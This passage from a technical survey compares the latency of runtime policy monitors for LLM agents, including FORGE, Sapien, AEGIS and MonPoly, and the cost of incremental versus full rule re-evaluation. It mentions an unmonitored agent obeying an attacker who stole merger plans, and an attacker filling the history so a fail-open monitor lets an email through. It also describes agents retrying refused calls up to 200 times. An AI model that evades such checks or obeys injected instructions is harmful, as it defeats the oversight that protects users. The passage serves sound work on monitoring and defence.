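| Recovery | After a refusal, the model reads the reasons and writes another message | Repeated attempts |

The workers can usually catch up while the model writes its next message, so the second part doesn't always delay the agent. They have less time when one message contains several calls. Timing only the check also leaves out any wait for an earlier call to finish.

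### FORGE with live agents and in replay

Palumbo and colleagues timed FORGE's checks in two tests. In the live test, GPT-5.2 worked through eight airline tasks from τ²-bench, chosen to cover bookings, changes, cancellations and some longer sequences, while Claude Opus 4.5 played the customer. They varied the number of agents running at once from 1 to 32. With 32 agents, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds at the server and 0.72 at the client. The server figure covers processing inside the monitor, and the client figure adds the wrapper's own work, transport and response handling.

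Roughly three quarters of the wait therefore came from outside the monitor. Even if an incremental engine cut the monitor's processing time to zero, the agent would still wait about half a millisecond. For conversations like these, an operator would reduce the delay more by moving the monitor closer to the agent than by changing the evaluator.

That conclusion holds only for short runs. The replay test used 998 recorded calls from 128 sessions, or about eight calls per session, far fewer than the 46 in an average coding session. The times also come from FORGE's current engine, which is not incremental, so they show only that such an engine can be fast on short histories. The airline test doesn't contradict the estimate of 50 milliseconds for the last full evaluation in a dense run of 1,000 events. The timings of the February version, which used DDlog, don't show how much delay the engine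 added, because they cover whole tasks and the engine's share of that time is too small to detect.

Thirty-two agents are also a light load. In the February tests, GPT-5.2 took around 40 seconds per airline conversation. At eight checks per conversation, 32 such agents request about six checks a second, so requests would rarely have to queue.

The replay test applied a much heavier load. A program sent the 998 calls to the monitor 100 times through 64 connections, and repeated this five times at each level of concurrency. FORGE reached about 24,000 decisions per second, which would be enough for 120,000 agents that each propose a call every five seconds, if recording their events took no work.

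But recording does take work, and the replay left it out. All the calls ran against the same finished graph, which the workers had already loaded and warmed up. No event arrived during the timing, so no worker had to add an edge or update an earlier conclusion, which is the work that incremental evaluation is meant to reduce. The replay also excluded model calls, tool execution and the client's instrumentation. The live test had growing graphs but hardly any load, so neither test combined growing graphs with the replay's heavy load, as a busy service would.

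Throughput doesn't translate directly into delay either. If 32 requests were in progress at the peak rate of 24,000 per second, each spent an average of 1.3 milliseconds in the system (32/24,000 of a second). That is seven times the live median at the server, probably in part because requests have to wait when all the workers are busy.

### The slowest 1% of checks

A low median check time doesn't rule out long delays, because a run includes many checks. Suppose 99% of a monitor's checks take one millisecond and the other 1% take five seconds. The median is one millisecond, but in a run with 471 tool calls, the longest among the best attempts on WeaveBench, about five slow checks would add about 24 seconds. All the other checks together would add half a second. If slow checks occur at random, even a session of 46 calls has a 37% chance of at least one.

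For this reason, engineers usually report the median along with the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish. Palumbo and colleagues report their medians with 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely they know the median but not how long the slow checks took.

A spread is available for a simpler monitor. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a filter that extracts all the text from a call's arguments and searches it for 22 patterns, such as database commands hidden in a text field. It then compares the call with a written policy. The filter is almost stateless: the only history it uses is a count of each agent's recent requests, which it limits to 100 per minute. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the median was 8.3 milliseconds, the 95th percentile 14.7 and the 99th percentile 23.1. (A chart in the same paper gives 8.1, 16.1 and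 20.8.)

The 99th percentile is less than three times the median, which is a narrow spread. That makes sense for a filter whose work depends mainly on the size of one call. A monitor that evaluates rules over a history has more ways to be slow, and its slow checks don't occur at random:

- Full re-evaluation is slowest at the end of long runs, often just when the agent is about to publish or send its work.
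- A check may arrive right after a withdrawal. In the dense run of 1,000 events, clearing one document took an estimated 150 milliseconds with delete-and-rederive, and a verdict requested in that time has to wait.
- The first check after a restart or a change of policy may have to wait for the engine to load the graph or compile the rules. FORGE's replay excluded startup and warm-up.
- Some rules call a language model. FORGE's policy for the personal assistant with four agents has a condition that asks a model whether a reply gives reasons for the user being unavailable.

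The delay is longest when a monitor has to write new rules during the run. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete the items on a to-do list, *Sapien* can leave part of its policy blank until the agent has read the list. A language model then fills in that part. This step took between 74 and 196 seconds per affected task, depending on the model.

Human review adds even more delay. AEGIS suspends the agent while a high-risk call awaits a human reviewer, and it checks for a decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. Even if the reviewer approves at once, the polling interval delays the answer by about a second on average, which is 120 times the filter's median delay.

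An attacker may also try to slow the checks down, for example by burying text deep inside a call's arguments. AEGIS searches at most 32 levels and 10,000 pieces of text, and treats anything beyond those limits as suspicious. A history-based monitor needs a similar rule for time. If it allowed an action whenever the evaluation missed a deadline, an attacker could get an email through by first filling the history with events. Refusing the action is safer, but each refusal leads to another model call, so a monitor with many slow checks also causes more retries.

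### Times for other monitors

*Sapien* reports that, as with FORGE, the decision itself takes little of the time. Checking a call against the policy's automaton and its conditions in code took less than a millisecond, while intercepting the call through a proxy and logging it added about 15 to 45 milliseconds on Toolathlon.

For conditions that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, *Sapien*'s policies send a yes-or-no question to a language model. These questions added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per AgentDojo task. Tasks averaged 0.6 questions, so each question took about two to six seconds. The model receives only the texts it has to compare, so a model that had to read the whole history before each call would probably take longer.

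Kekatos and colleagues measured how fast MonPoly processes recorded events. On a log of 357 events from STAC, it processed 52,000 to 179,000 events per second, which works out to 6 to 19 microseconds per event. When they repeated the log ten or fifty times, the average fell to about two microseconds, because starting the program took up much of the time on the short log. On a log derived from AgentDojo, MonPoly reached about 800,000 events per second. Memory use stayed between 8 and 14 megabytes, which fits formulas that need little history.

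| Monitor | Time per check or event | What the time includes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | 1 to 19 microseconds, average | Reading events from a log and testing a formula | Offline, no agent waiting |
| FORGE, server | 0.19 ms, median | Processing in the monitor | 32 live agents, short sessions |
| FORGE, client | 0.72 ms, median | The same, with instrumentation and transport | 32 live agents, short sessions |
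| *Sapien*, conditions in code | Under 1 ms | The policy check alone | AgentDojo and Toolathlon |
| AEGIS | 8.3 ms, median | Text extraction, web request, patterns and policy | 1,000 calls in a row on a local installation |
| *Sapien*, question to a model | About 2 to 6 seconds, average | A model call over the network | AgentDojo |

The table can't be used to rank these monitors because its figures measure different things. AEGIS, which looks at one call, takes more than eleven times as long as FORGE, which evaluates several dozen rules over a graph. The two were tested on different machines with different software, and the AEGIS time includes a web request and the extraction of text from every argument, so the gap doesn't show that text patterns are harder to evaluate than recursive rules. MonPoly has the shortest time, but that time is an average over a file that was complete before the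 test began, with no transport and no waiting for new events.

The policies differ as much as the hardware does. The MonPoly tests used formulas without recursion on events that a script had already sorted into classes, while FORGE's airline policy requires finding confirmations and reservation details in a conversation. Comparing evaluation methods would require varying the length of the run on the same machine with the same policy, and none of these tests did that. Only the difference between code and a language model is large enough to be clear despite these variations. Querying a model takes seconds, and most of the other times are a few milliseconds or less.

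### Refusals and the length of a task

Checks account for almost none of the extra time that a monitored task takes. Eight checks at 0.72 milliseconds each take about 6 milliseconds in total, while an unmonitored customer-service conversation in the February tests took between 33 and 116 seconds on average, depending on the model and the domain. But Palumbo and colleagues put the overhead on τ²-bench at under 7%, which would be as much as two seconds even for the shortest of these averages. They call the figure a median in one place and a mean in another, and at least one mean is higher, since conversations took 7.9% longer on average with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the airline agent.

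The median and mean reflect refusals differently because refusals are concentrated in a few conversations. FORGE refused at least one call in 199 of the 1,968 monitored conversations, or about one in ten. The median conversation contains no refusal, so the median says little about the time refusals add. The mean includes them, but with one refusal for every eight conversations, even five seconds per refusal would add only 0.6 seconds to it. The rest of the overhead must come from recording messages, conversations that took a different course, or ordinary variation in how quickly the models answered.

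On AgentDojo, FORGE's median overhead was about 6%, but the mean time per task rose 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds. A minority of tasks must therefore have become much longer.

The attempted theft of the merger plans and the queries to the database of drug labels (pharmacovigilance) are smaller tests that show what happens when refusals are common. For the merger plans, Palumbo and colleagues tried both the taint policy and a clearance policy, which forbids an agent to read files above its own clearance or to email anyone with a lower one. All times in the table are means.

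| Test | Calls refused | Without FORGE | With FORGE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance policy, agent cleared to "secret" | 16 | 5.3 s | 7.6 s | 43% |
| Clearance policy, agent cleared to "top secret" | 9 | 5.3 s | 7.9 s | 49% |
| Taint policy | 6 | 5.3 s | 11.1 s | 109% |
| Pharmacovigilance | 40 | 59.4 s | 67.3 s | 13% |

(The paper's summary gives about 20% for the last test. That matches the rise in cost, from $0.059 to $0.071 per trial, but not the rise in time.)

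The taint policy refused the fewest calls but had the longest tasks, so the number of refusals is a poor guide to the delay. Each of the first three rows covers only ten tasks, five with an attack and five without, so a few slow answers from the model could account for much of the difference. The delay also depends on what the agent does after a refusal. It may give up on the email at once, try different wording, or go back to the files. The comparison with the unmonitored agent is also skewed, because that agent obeyed the attacker every time, and sending the plans immediately can be quicker than finding a permitted way to finish.

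The pharmacovigilance test gives a rough estimate of the delay per refusal, since every refusal leads to a request for approval and a second query. Forty refusals in 15 trials added 7.9 seconds per trial, or about three seconds per refusal. In the February version of the test, the supervisor deliberately turned down the first request for approval. FORGE refused 110 calls, and the mean time rose from 65.8 to 102.5 seconds, or five seconds per refusal. This delay comes from model calls, so a faster rule engine would hardly reduce it.

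*Sapien* found that each new proposal after a refusal took 4.4 to 8.5 seconds on AgentDojo and 7.2 to 10.7 seconds on Toolathlon, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, where its policies refused about two calls per task, the agent found an acceptable call within one retry 84% of the time. On AgentDojo, refusals were rare but harder to recover from. Only 17 of 54 refused calls were followed by a permitted one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of these refusals blocked the action the task required, such as changing a payment, so the agent had no alternative and either repeated the call or gave up. Because giving up early shortens a run, an overly strict policy can improve the average time while reducing the number of completed tasks.

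When a fixed list of permitted tools lacked one they believed they needed, some Toolathlon agents kept retrying until they reached a limit of 200 attempts. An operator can prevent this by lowering the limit or by explaining in the refusal message what would make the action acceptable.

A false alarm adds as much delay as a justified refusal. AEGIS flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them ordinary database queries containing "or". Yuan and colleagues say a typical model call takes between one and 30 seconds. If each false alarm leads to one more model call, it adds at least 12 milliseconds to the average harmless call, which is more than the filter's median delay. Making the pattern for "or" more precise would therefore save more time than making the filter faster.

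FORGE's overhead on customer-service tasks fell from about 20% in the February tests to under 7% in the later ones. Fewer refusals are a more likely explanation than the change of engine. The February tests used six tasks chosen to provoke violations, and the monitored agents had to learn the rules by being refused. The later tests covered all 164 airline and retail tasks, and the agents had the written policy in their instructions.

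*Sapien* also shows its policy to the agent before the work starts. On the Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with and without a policy, having one reduced model calls by about 20%. The average Toolathlon task still took longer with a policy, 679 seconds compared with 548, because a language model first spent 148 seconds writing it. The rest of the task took 531 seconds, slightly less than the whole task took without a policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, there was much less time to save, and writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time.

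## When updating is faster than starting again

For every update, however small, an incremental engine has to open a transaction, schedule its operators and confirm that the step is complete. An evaluator that starts over skips this work, so it can finish first on a short run.

### A cost model with assumed constants

The model has three constants. All three are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

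- Starting over takes 50 nanoseconds for every edge in the run so far.
- Updating takes 200 microseconds each time, regardless of what has changed.
- Updating takes another 500 nanoseconds for every new edge.

Earlier estimates used 100 nanoseconds per edge visit for both methods. Here, the time per visit is lower when starting over, because a one-off evaluator stores no counts or timestamps, and higher when updating, because an incremental engine has to index each change.

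If each event depends on all earlier ones, the n-th event brings n−1 new edges, and the run then has n(n−1)/2 edges in total. In nanoseconds, one check takes:

starting over: 50 × n(n−1)/2 = 25n(n−1)

updating: 200,000 + 500(n−1)

The two methods take the same time when n² − 21n − 7,980 = 0, which gives about 100 events, and each then takes a quarter of a millisecond. At 1,000 events, starting over takes 25 milliseconds and updating takes 0.7.

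If each event depends only on the one before it, starting over takes 50(n−1) nanoseconds for n events, while updating always takes 200,500 nanoseconds. Updating becomes faster at about 4,000 events. At 1,000 events, starting over is four times as fast.

The fixed cost is the least certain of the three constants. On a dense graph the crossover grows roughly with its square root, but on a chain it grows in direct proportion:

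| Fixed cost of an update | Crossover, dense graph | Crossover, chain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 microseconds | 40 events | 410 events |
| 200 microseconds | 100 events | 4,000 events |
| 2 milliseconds | 290 events | 40,000 events |

These figures compare single checks, but an operator who pays for the computing also has to count the early checks, where updating was slower. If the monitor checks every event, updating and starting again have used the same total computing time after about 170 events on a dense graph and 8,000 on a chain.

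The crossover of 4,000 events for chains is probably too high, because the model leaves out the overhead of each round. Semi-naive evaluation moves a label one edge per round, so starting over on a chain of that length can take thousands of rounds. If each round added one microsecond, the crossover would fall to about 190 events.

### Where actual runs fall

The table applies the dense version of the model to runs reported in 2026. It counts two events per tool call plus some messages, except for the run in *QwenGyre*, where the number of messages is known.

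| Run | Tool calls | Events | Starting over | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE's replay test, average session | 8 | about 25 | 0.015 ms | 0.21 ms |
| *AgentLogs*, average coding session | 46 | about 100 | 0.25 ms | 0.25 ms |
| *WeaveBench*, median of the best attempts | 76 | about 150 | 0.56 ms | 0.27 ms |
| *WeaveBench*, longest of the best attempts | 471 | about 950 | 23 ms | 0.67 ms |
| *QwenGyre*, building a software library | not counted | 1,347 | 45 ms | 0.87 ms |
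| *SWE-INTERACT*, longest session | over 1,000 steps | about 2,000 | 100 ms | 1.2 ms |

The average coding session is right at the crossover, where updating and starting over take about the same time. A few very long sessions can pull up an average, so the typical session may well be shorter, which would make starting over faster. If the events formed chains, starting over would be faster for every run in the table, at least if rounds added no time of their own.

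Palumbo and colleagues expect incremental evaluation to help with long tasks. They note that it has its own overhead, but that newer engines such as FlowLog may bring the crossover with Soufflé "within reach for long-horizon sessions". They don't say how many events that would take. FORGE's graphs are dense within a single context, so a session of a few hundred events would be past the crossover under the assumed constants.

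At 1,000 events, updating saves only 24 milliseconds per check, too little for a user to notice. Over the whole run, it reduces total computing time from 8.3 to 0.45 seconds.

### What the measurements show

The 2026 paper *FlowLog* has the clearest published comparison of updating and recomputing. The test program is DOOP, a Java analysis, applied to the web server Tomcat. Its main relation contains 4,986,481 derived facts, and deleting one input fact removed only one of them. The update took about 7 milliseconds, while recomputing everything took 2.23 seconds, 320 times as long.

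This is close to the best case for updating, because the change affected only one conclusion. Even so, 7 milliseconds is 35 times the assumed fixed overhead. If all of it were fixed overhead, a run on a dense graph would have to reach about 540 events before updating became faster than starting again, and only the three longest runs in the table would benefit. A monitor's policy would probably compile to a smaller program with less to schedule, but neither FlowLog paper reports update times for such a program.

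FORGE's measurements suggest an error in the other direction. The model predicts 15 microseconds for starting over at 25 events, but FORGE's median check took 190 microseconds at the server, including synchronisation and queueing. Full re-evaluation evidently has a fixed overhead too. If that overhead were 150 microseconds, the crossover on a dense graph would drop from 100 events to 56, because the crossover depends on the difference between the two methods' fixed overheads.

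Stephenson compares differential dataflow with delete-and-rederive for changes of different sizes. The table shows the results, in seconds, for the transitive closure of an artificial graph with ten times as many edges as nodes. "Starting over" means computing the closure of the edges that remain after the deletion.

| Edges deleted | Differential dataflow, updating | Differential dataflow, starting over | Delete-and-rederive, updating | Same engine, starting over |
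|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 2.36 | 0.78 | 1.31 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 2.40 | 2.28 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 2.57 | 1.51 | 1.84 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 3.83 | 0.63 | 1.72 | 0.20 |

With differential dataflow, updating was faster than starting again until somewhere between 10% and 25% of the edges changed. With delete-and-rederive, updating was already slower at 1%. Additions were also slow in the engine without differential dataflow. Adding the last 1% of the edges took 1.55 seconds, while computing the whole closure took 1.30 seconds. This is probably because the engine uses the whole materialisation as its first delta.

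The fast updates used more memory. For a graph that occupied about 100 kilobytes on disk, the differential version used 521 megabytes at its peak, about twice as much as the delete-and-rederive engine. On a program with over 100 rules, the indexed differential version ran out of memory. An earlier differential version without the extra indexes needed only 446 megabytes, while the delete-and-rederive engine needed more than 25 gigabytes. These are single prototypes, which the paper's references credit to Bruno Rucy and Merlin Kramer, so the memory figures may reflect the implementations as much as the methods. DDlog and FlowLog both run on differential dataflow, but in the 2026 tests DDlog used a median of 6.3 times as much memory as FlowLog.

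Hu and colleagues looked for the break-even point by increasing the size of the deletion in each dataset until at least one of their two methods that use counts took roughly as long as starting over. The table shows five of their eight tests, with times in seconds.

| Dataset and rules | Input facts deleted | DRed | DRed with counts | B/F with counts | Starting over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactome, upper-bound rules | 68% | 6,320 | 31 | 39 | 31 |
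| UOBM, upper-bound rules | 50% | 3,660 | 1,540 | 1,640 | 1,560 |
| Uniprot (proteins), recursive rules | 47% | 3,470 | 1,570 | 1,920 | 1,980 |
| Claros, with added hard rules | 8% | 17,810 | 5,010 | 3,490 | 3,360 |
| Paths from a single source | 2% | 7,240 | 74 | 7,900 | 68 |

Plain DRed was slower than starting over in all eight tests. On the dataset of paths, it was slower even for small changes, taking 1,685 seconds to delete 1,000 facts when recomputing the results took about 70.

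The break-even points range from 2% to 69% of the input, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether an engine should update or start over. The number of conclusions that depend on the change matters more. Clearing one of the two untrusted documents in the earlier example changes a single input fact, but DRed's 1.5 million edge visits would take 750 milliseconds under this model. Starting over would take 25 milliseconds, and an update with plain counting would take 0.7.

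An engine can also support both methods and switch between them. *Towards Elastic Incrementalization for Datalog* (Zhao, Subotić, Raghothaman and Scholz, 2021) describes a version of Soufflé that recomputes the results when a change affects a large part of them and updates them when the effect is small. A monitor could do something similar as a run grows, starting over for the first 100 events and then building the incremental state while the model writes its next message. Building that state for 100 events would take about 2.5 milliseconds at the assumed time per edge.

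None of these experiments shows where the crossover lies for an agent. The shortest full evaluation in Stephenson's tests took about 0.1 seconds, 400 times as long as the 0.25 milliseconds at which the model predicts the crossover on a dense graph. The tests confirm that updating is much faster for small changes to a large set of facts, provided the algorithm suits the rules. Measuring the crossover would require timing both methods on records of around 100 events.

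### What moves the crossover

Agents often summarise their older messages when the context fills up. A new event then depends only on the summary and the latest messages, so the number of edges grows more slowly. The labels are still correct, because the summary itself depends on everything it replaced. Suppose that each new event depends on a fixed number of the latest events:

| Events that each new event depends on | Crossover |
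|---|---|
| 1 | 4,011 events |
| 10 | 416 events |
| 50 | 116 events |
| All earlier events | 100 events |

Summaries therefore make little difference to when updating becomes faster than starting over, unless they leave very little context. But they reduce the benefit of updating in long runs because they make starting over faster. If each event depends on at most 100 others, starting over at 1,000 events takes 4.7 milliseconds instead of 25.

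In a run with several agents, whether updating is faster than starting again depends on how much of the record each check covers. With ten agents that never exchange messages and have produced equally many events, updating becomes faster than evaluating the entire record again at about 300 events in total. If the evaluator follows only the backward slice of the proposed action, it skips the other nine agents, and the crossover rises to 1,000 events, so an incremental engine becomes worth having later in the run.

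By contrast, updating is faster when agents share a history. Suppose a main agent passes its full context of 1,000 events to 20 sub-agents, and each proposes an action. Starting again for each one means going through the same 499,500 edges 20 times, which takes half a second of computing. Updating reuses the stored labels and takes 14 milliseconds in total.

That saving depends on how the monitor divides its work. If eight FORGE workers each maintained their own labels, every new event would require eight updates, while starting over would use only the worker handling the check. The point at which updating takes less computing time per check than starting over would then rise from 100 events to about 350 on a dense graph, although the agent's wait would stay the same. An operator could avoid the extra updates by sending all of a session's checks to one worker.

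The point at which updating becomes faster also depends on the policy's rules. If a policy computes Depends, the full set of dependent pairs, the work of starting over grows with the cube of the number of events, so updating becomes faster at only 43 events on a dense graph. This is a poor reason to adopt an incremental engine, though, because the update still takes a quarter of a second at 1,000 events. Starting over with labels instead of pairs takes only a tenth of that time.

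Join order can matter just as much. In the 2026 *FlowLog* demonstration, replacing a deliberately bad join order cut the time for a full evaluation from 6.5 to 2.2 seconds on Tomcat, and from 220 to 9.8 seconds on another Java program. The bad order made one join turn 8.4 million rows into 403 million. An operator should therefore fix slow rules before comparing updating with starting again. Otherwise, updating may seem to save work that a better rule would not have required.

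The 2025 paper *FlowLog* adds that incremental evaluation helps least in programs with a few computationally heavy rounds, because the engine maintains large intermediate results and then hardly uses them. A dense event graph produces such rounds, since a label reaches every later event in one round. A chain produces many light rounds, which suit FlowLog better. The fixed overhead of an update may therefore differ between the two shapes, although the model treats it as equal.

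An incremental engine normally has to rebuild its results when the policy changes, while an evaluator that starts over applies the new rules at the next check. Rebuilding the labels for a dense run of 1,000 events takes about 250 milliseconds at the assumed time per edge. Each later check saves about 24 milliseconds, so after eleven checks the engine has saved more time than the rebuild took. If the policy changes more often than once every eleven checks, starting over is faster.

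Compiling the new rules can take much longer than the rebuild. In the 2025 tests, compilation took about 10 seconds for small Soufflé programs and 30 seconds for large ones, so the delay affects both kinds of engine. A monitor can keep the old policy in force until the new program is ready, unless the change closes a security hole. Stephenson describes a single differential program that avoids this compilation by taking the rules as data. Adding or removing a rule is then an ordinary update, and the engine recomputes only the conclusions that the change affects.

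### What theory guarantees

*Answering Conjunctive Queries under Updates* (Berkholz, Keppeler and Schweikardt, 2017) covers single rules without recursion or negation. For the rules it calls q-hierarchical, an algorithm can process each added or deleted fact in constant time, then list the results with a constant delay between one and the next. Both times depend on the rule but not on the amount of data.

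To test a rule, write down the atoms in which each variable occurs. The rule is q-hierarchical if it meets two conditions:

1. For any two variables, the sets of atoms either have nothing in common or one contains the other.
2. If the atoms of x are only some of the atoms of y, and x appears in the conclusion, then y appears there too.

Three ways of writing an approval rule give different answers:

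```
Valid(p, r)    :- Approves(p, r), Supervisor(p).
Approved(r)    :- Approves(p, r), Supervisor(p).
HasApproval(a) :- Opens(a, r), Approves(p, r), Supervisor(p).
```

The rule for Valid meets both conditions. The constant-time algorithm groups approvals by person, so when Ada loses her role, it makes a single change by marking her group as inactive. DBSP has to cancel each of her approvals.

The rule for Approved fails the second condition because p occurs in both atoms but not in the conclusion. A record that Ada approved may have another valid approval, so knowing that her group is inactive isn't enough to determine which records are still approved. The rule for HasApproval fails the first condition because r and p share the atom Approves, but each also occurs in an atom without the other.

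Berkholz and colleagues prove a lower bound for rules that fail the test and use each relation only once. With n objects in the data, no algorithm can keep both the update time and the delay below n^(1−ε), for any ε above zero. The proof assumes the conjecture that multiplying a fixed n-by-n matrix of zeros and ones by n vectors, which arrive one at a time, takes close to n³ steps.

The lower bound applies to the worst case and to listing all results, but a monitor checks one action at a time. To decide whether call a has an approval, the monitor can look up who approved that record and check each person's role. With three approvals, that takes three lookups, even though the rule fails the test.

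The theorem doesn't cover taint rules, which are recursive; evaluating them is a reachability problem. As long as a run only adds events, the evaluator reads each edge once, and no algorithm that must read every edge can be faster by more than a constant factor.

Withdrawals make the problem harder. *Unifying and Strengthening Hardness for Dynamic Problems via the Online Matrix-Vector Multiplication Conjecture* (Henzinger, Krinninger, Nanongkai and Saranurak, 2015) assumes the same matrix conjecture and shows that if edges can be added and deleted, no algorithm can maintain reachability between two nodes with updates in n^(1−ε) steps and answers in n^(2−ε), where n is the number of nodes. The hard cases include graphs without cycles, so the result may still apply to event graphs, which only run forward in time. A monitor would face a comparable situation if a reviewer reclassified many documents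 between one proposed action and the next, and each action depended on a different set of events.

The lack of cycles helps avoid long sequences of rounds. Patnaik and Immerman (1997) proved in *Dyn-FO* that, on an acyclic graph, a fixed, non-recursive query can update the transitive closure after any single edge is added or deleted. Suppose the edge from u to v is deleted, and x could previously reach y through it. Then x can still reach y exactly when there is another edge, from u′ to v′, such that x reaches u′, u′ reaches u, v′ does not reach u, and v′ reaches y. The query can check these conditions in the old closure. In *Reachability Is in DynFO*, Datta, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) extended the result to graphs with cycles.

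The query may still have to compare many pairs with many edges, so on a dense graph it can do far more work than starting over. Its advantage is that it needs only a fixed number of sequential steps, and a parallel computer can divide the rest of the work among its processors.
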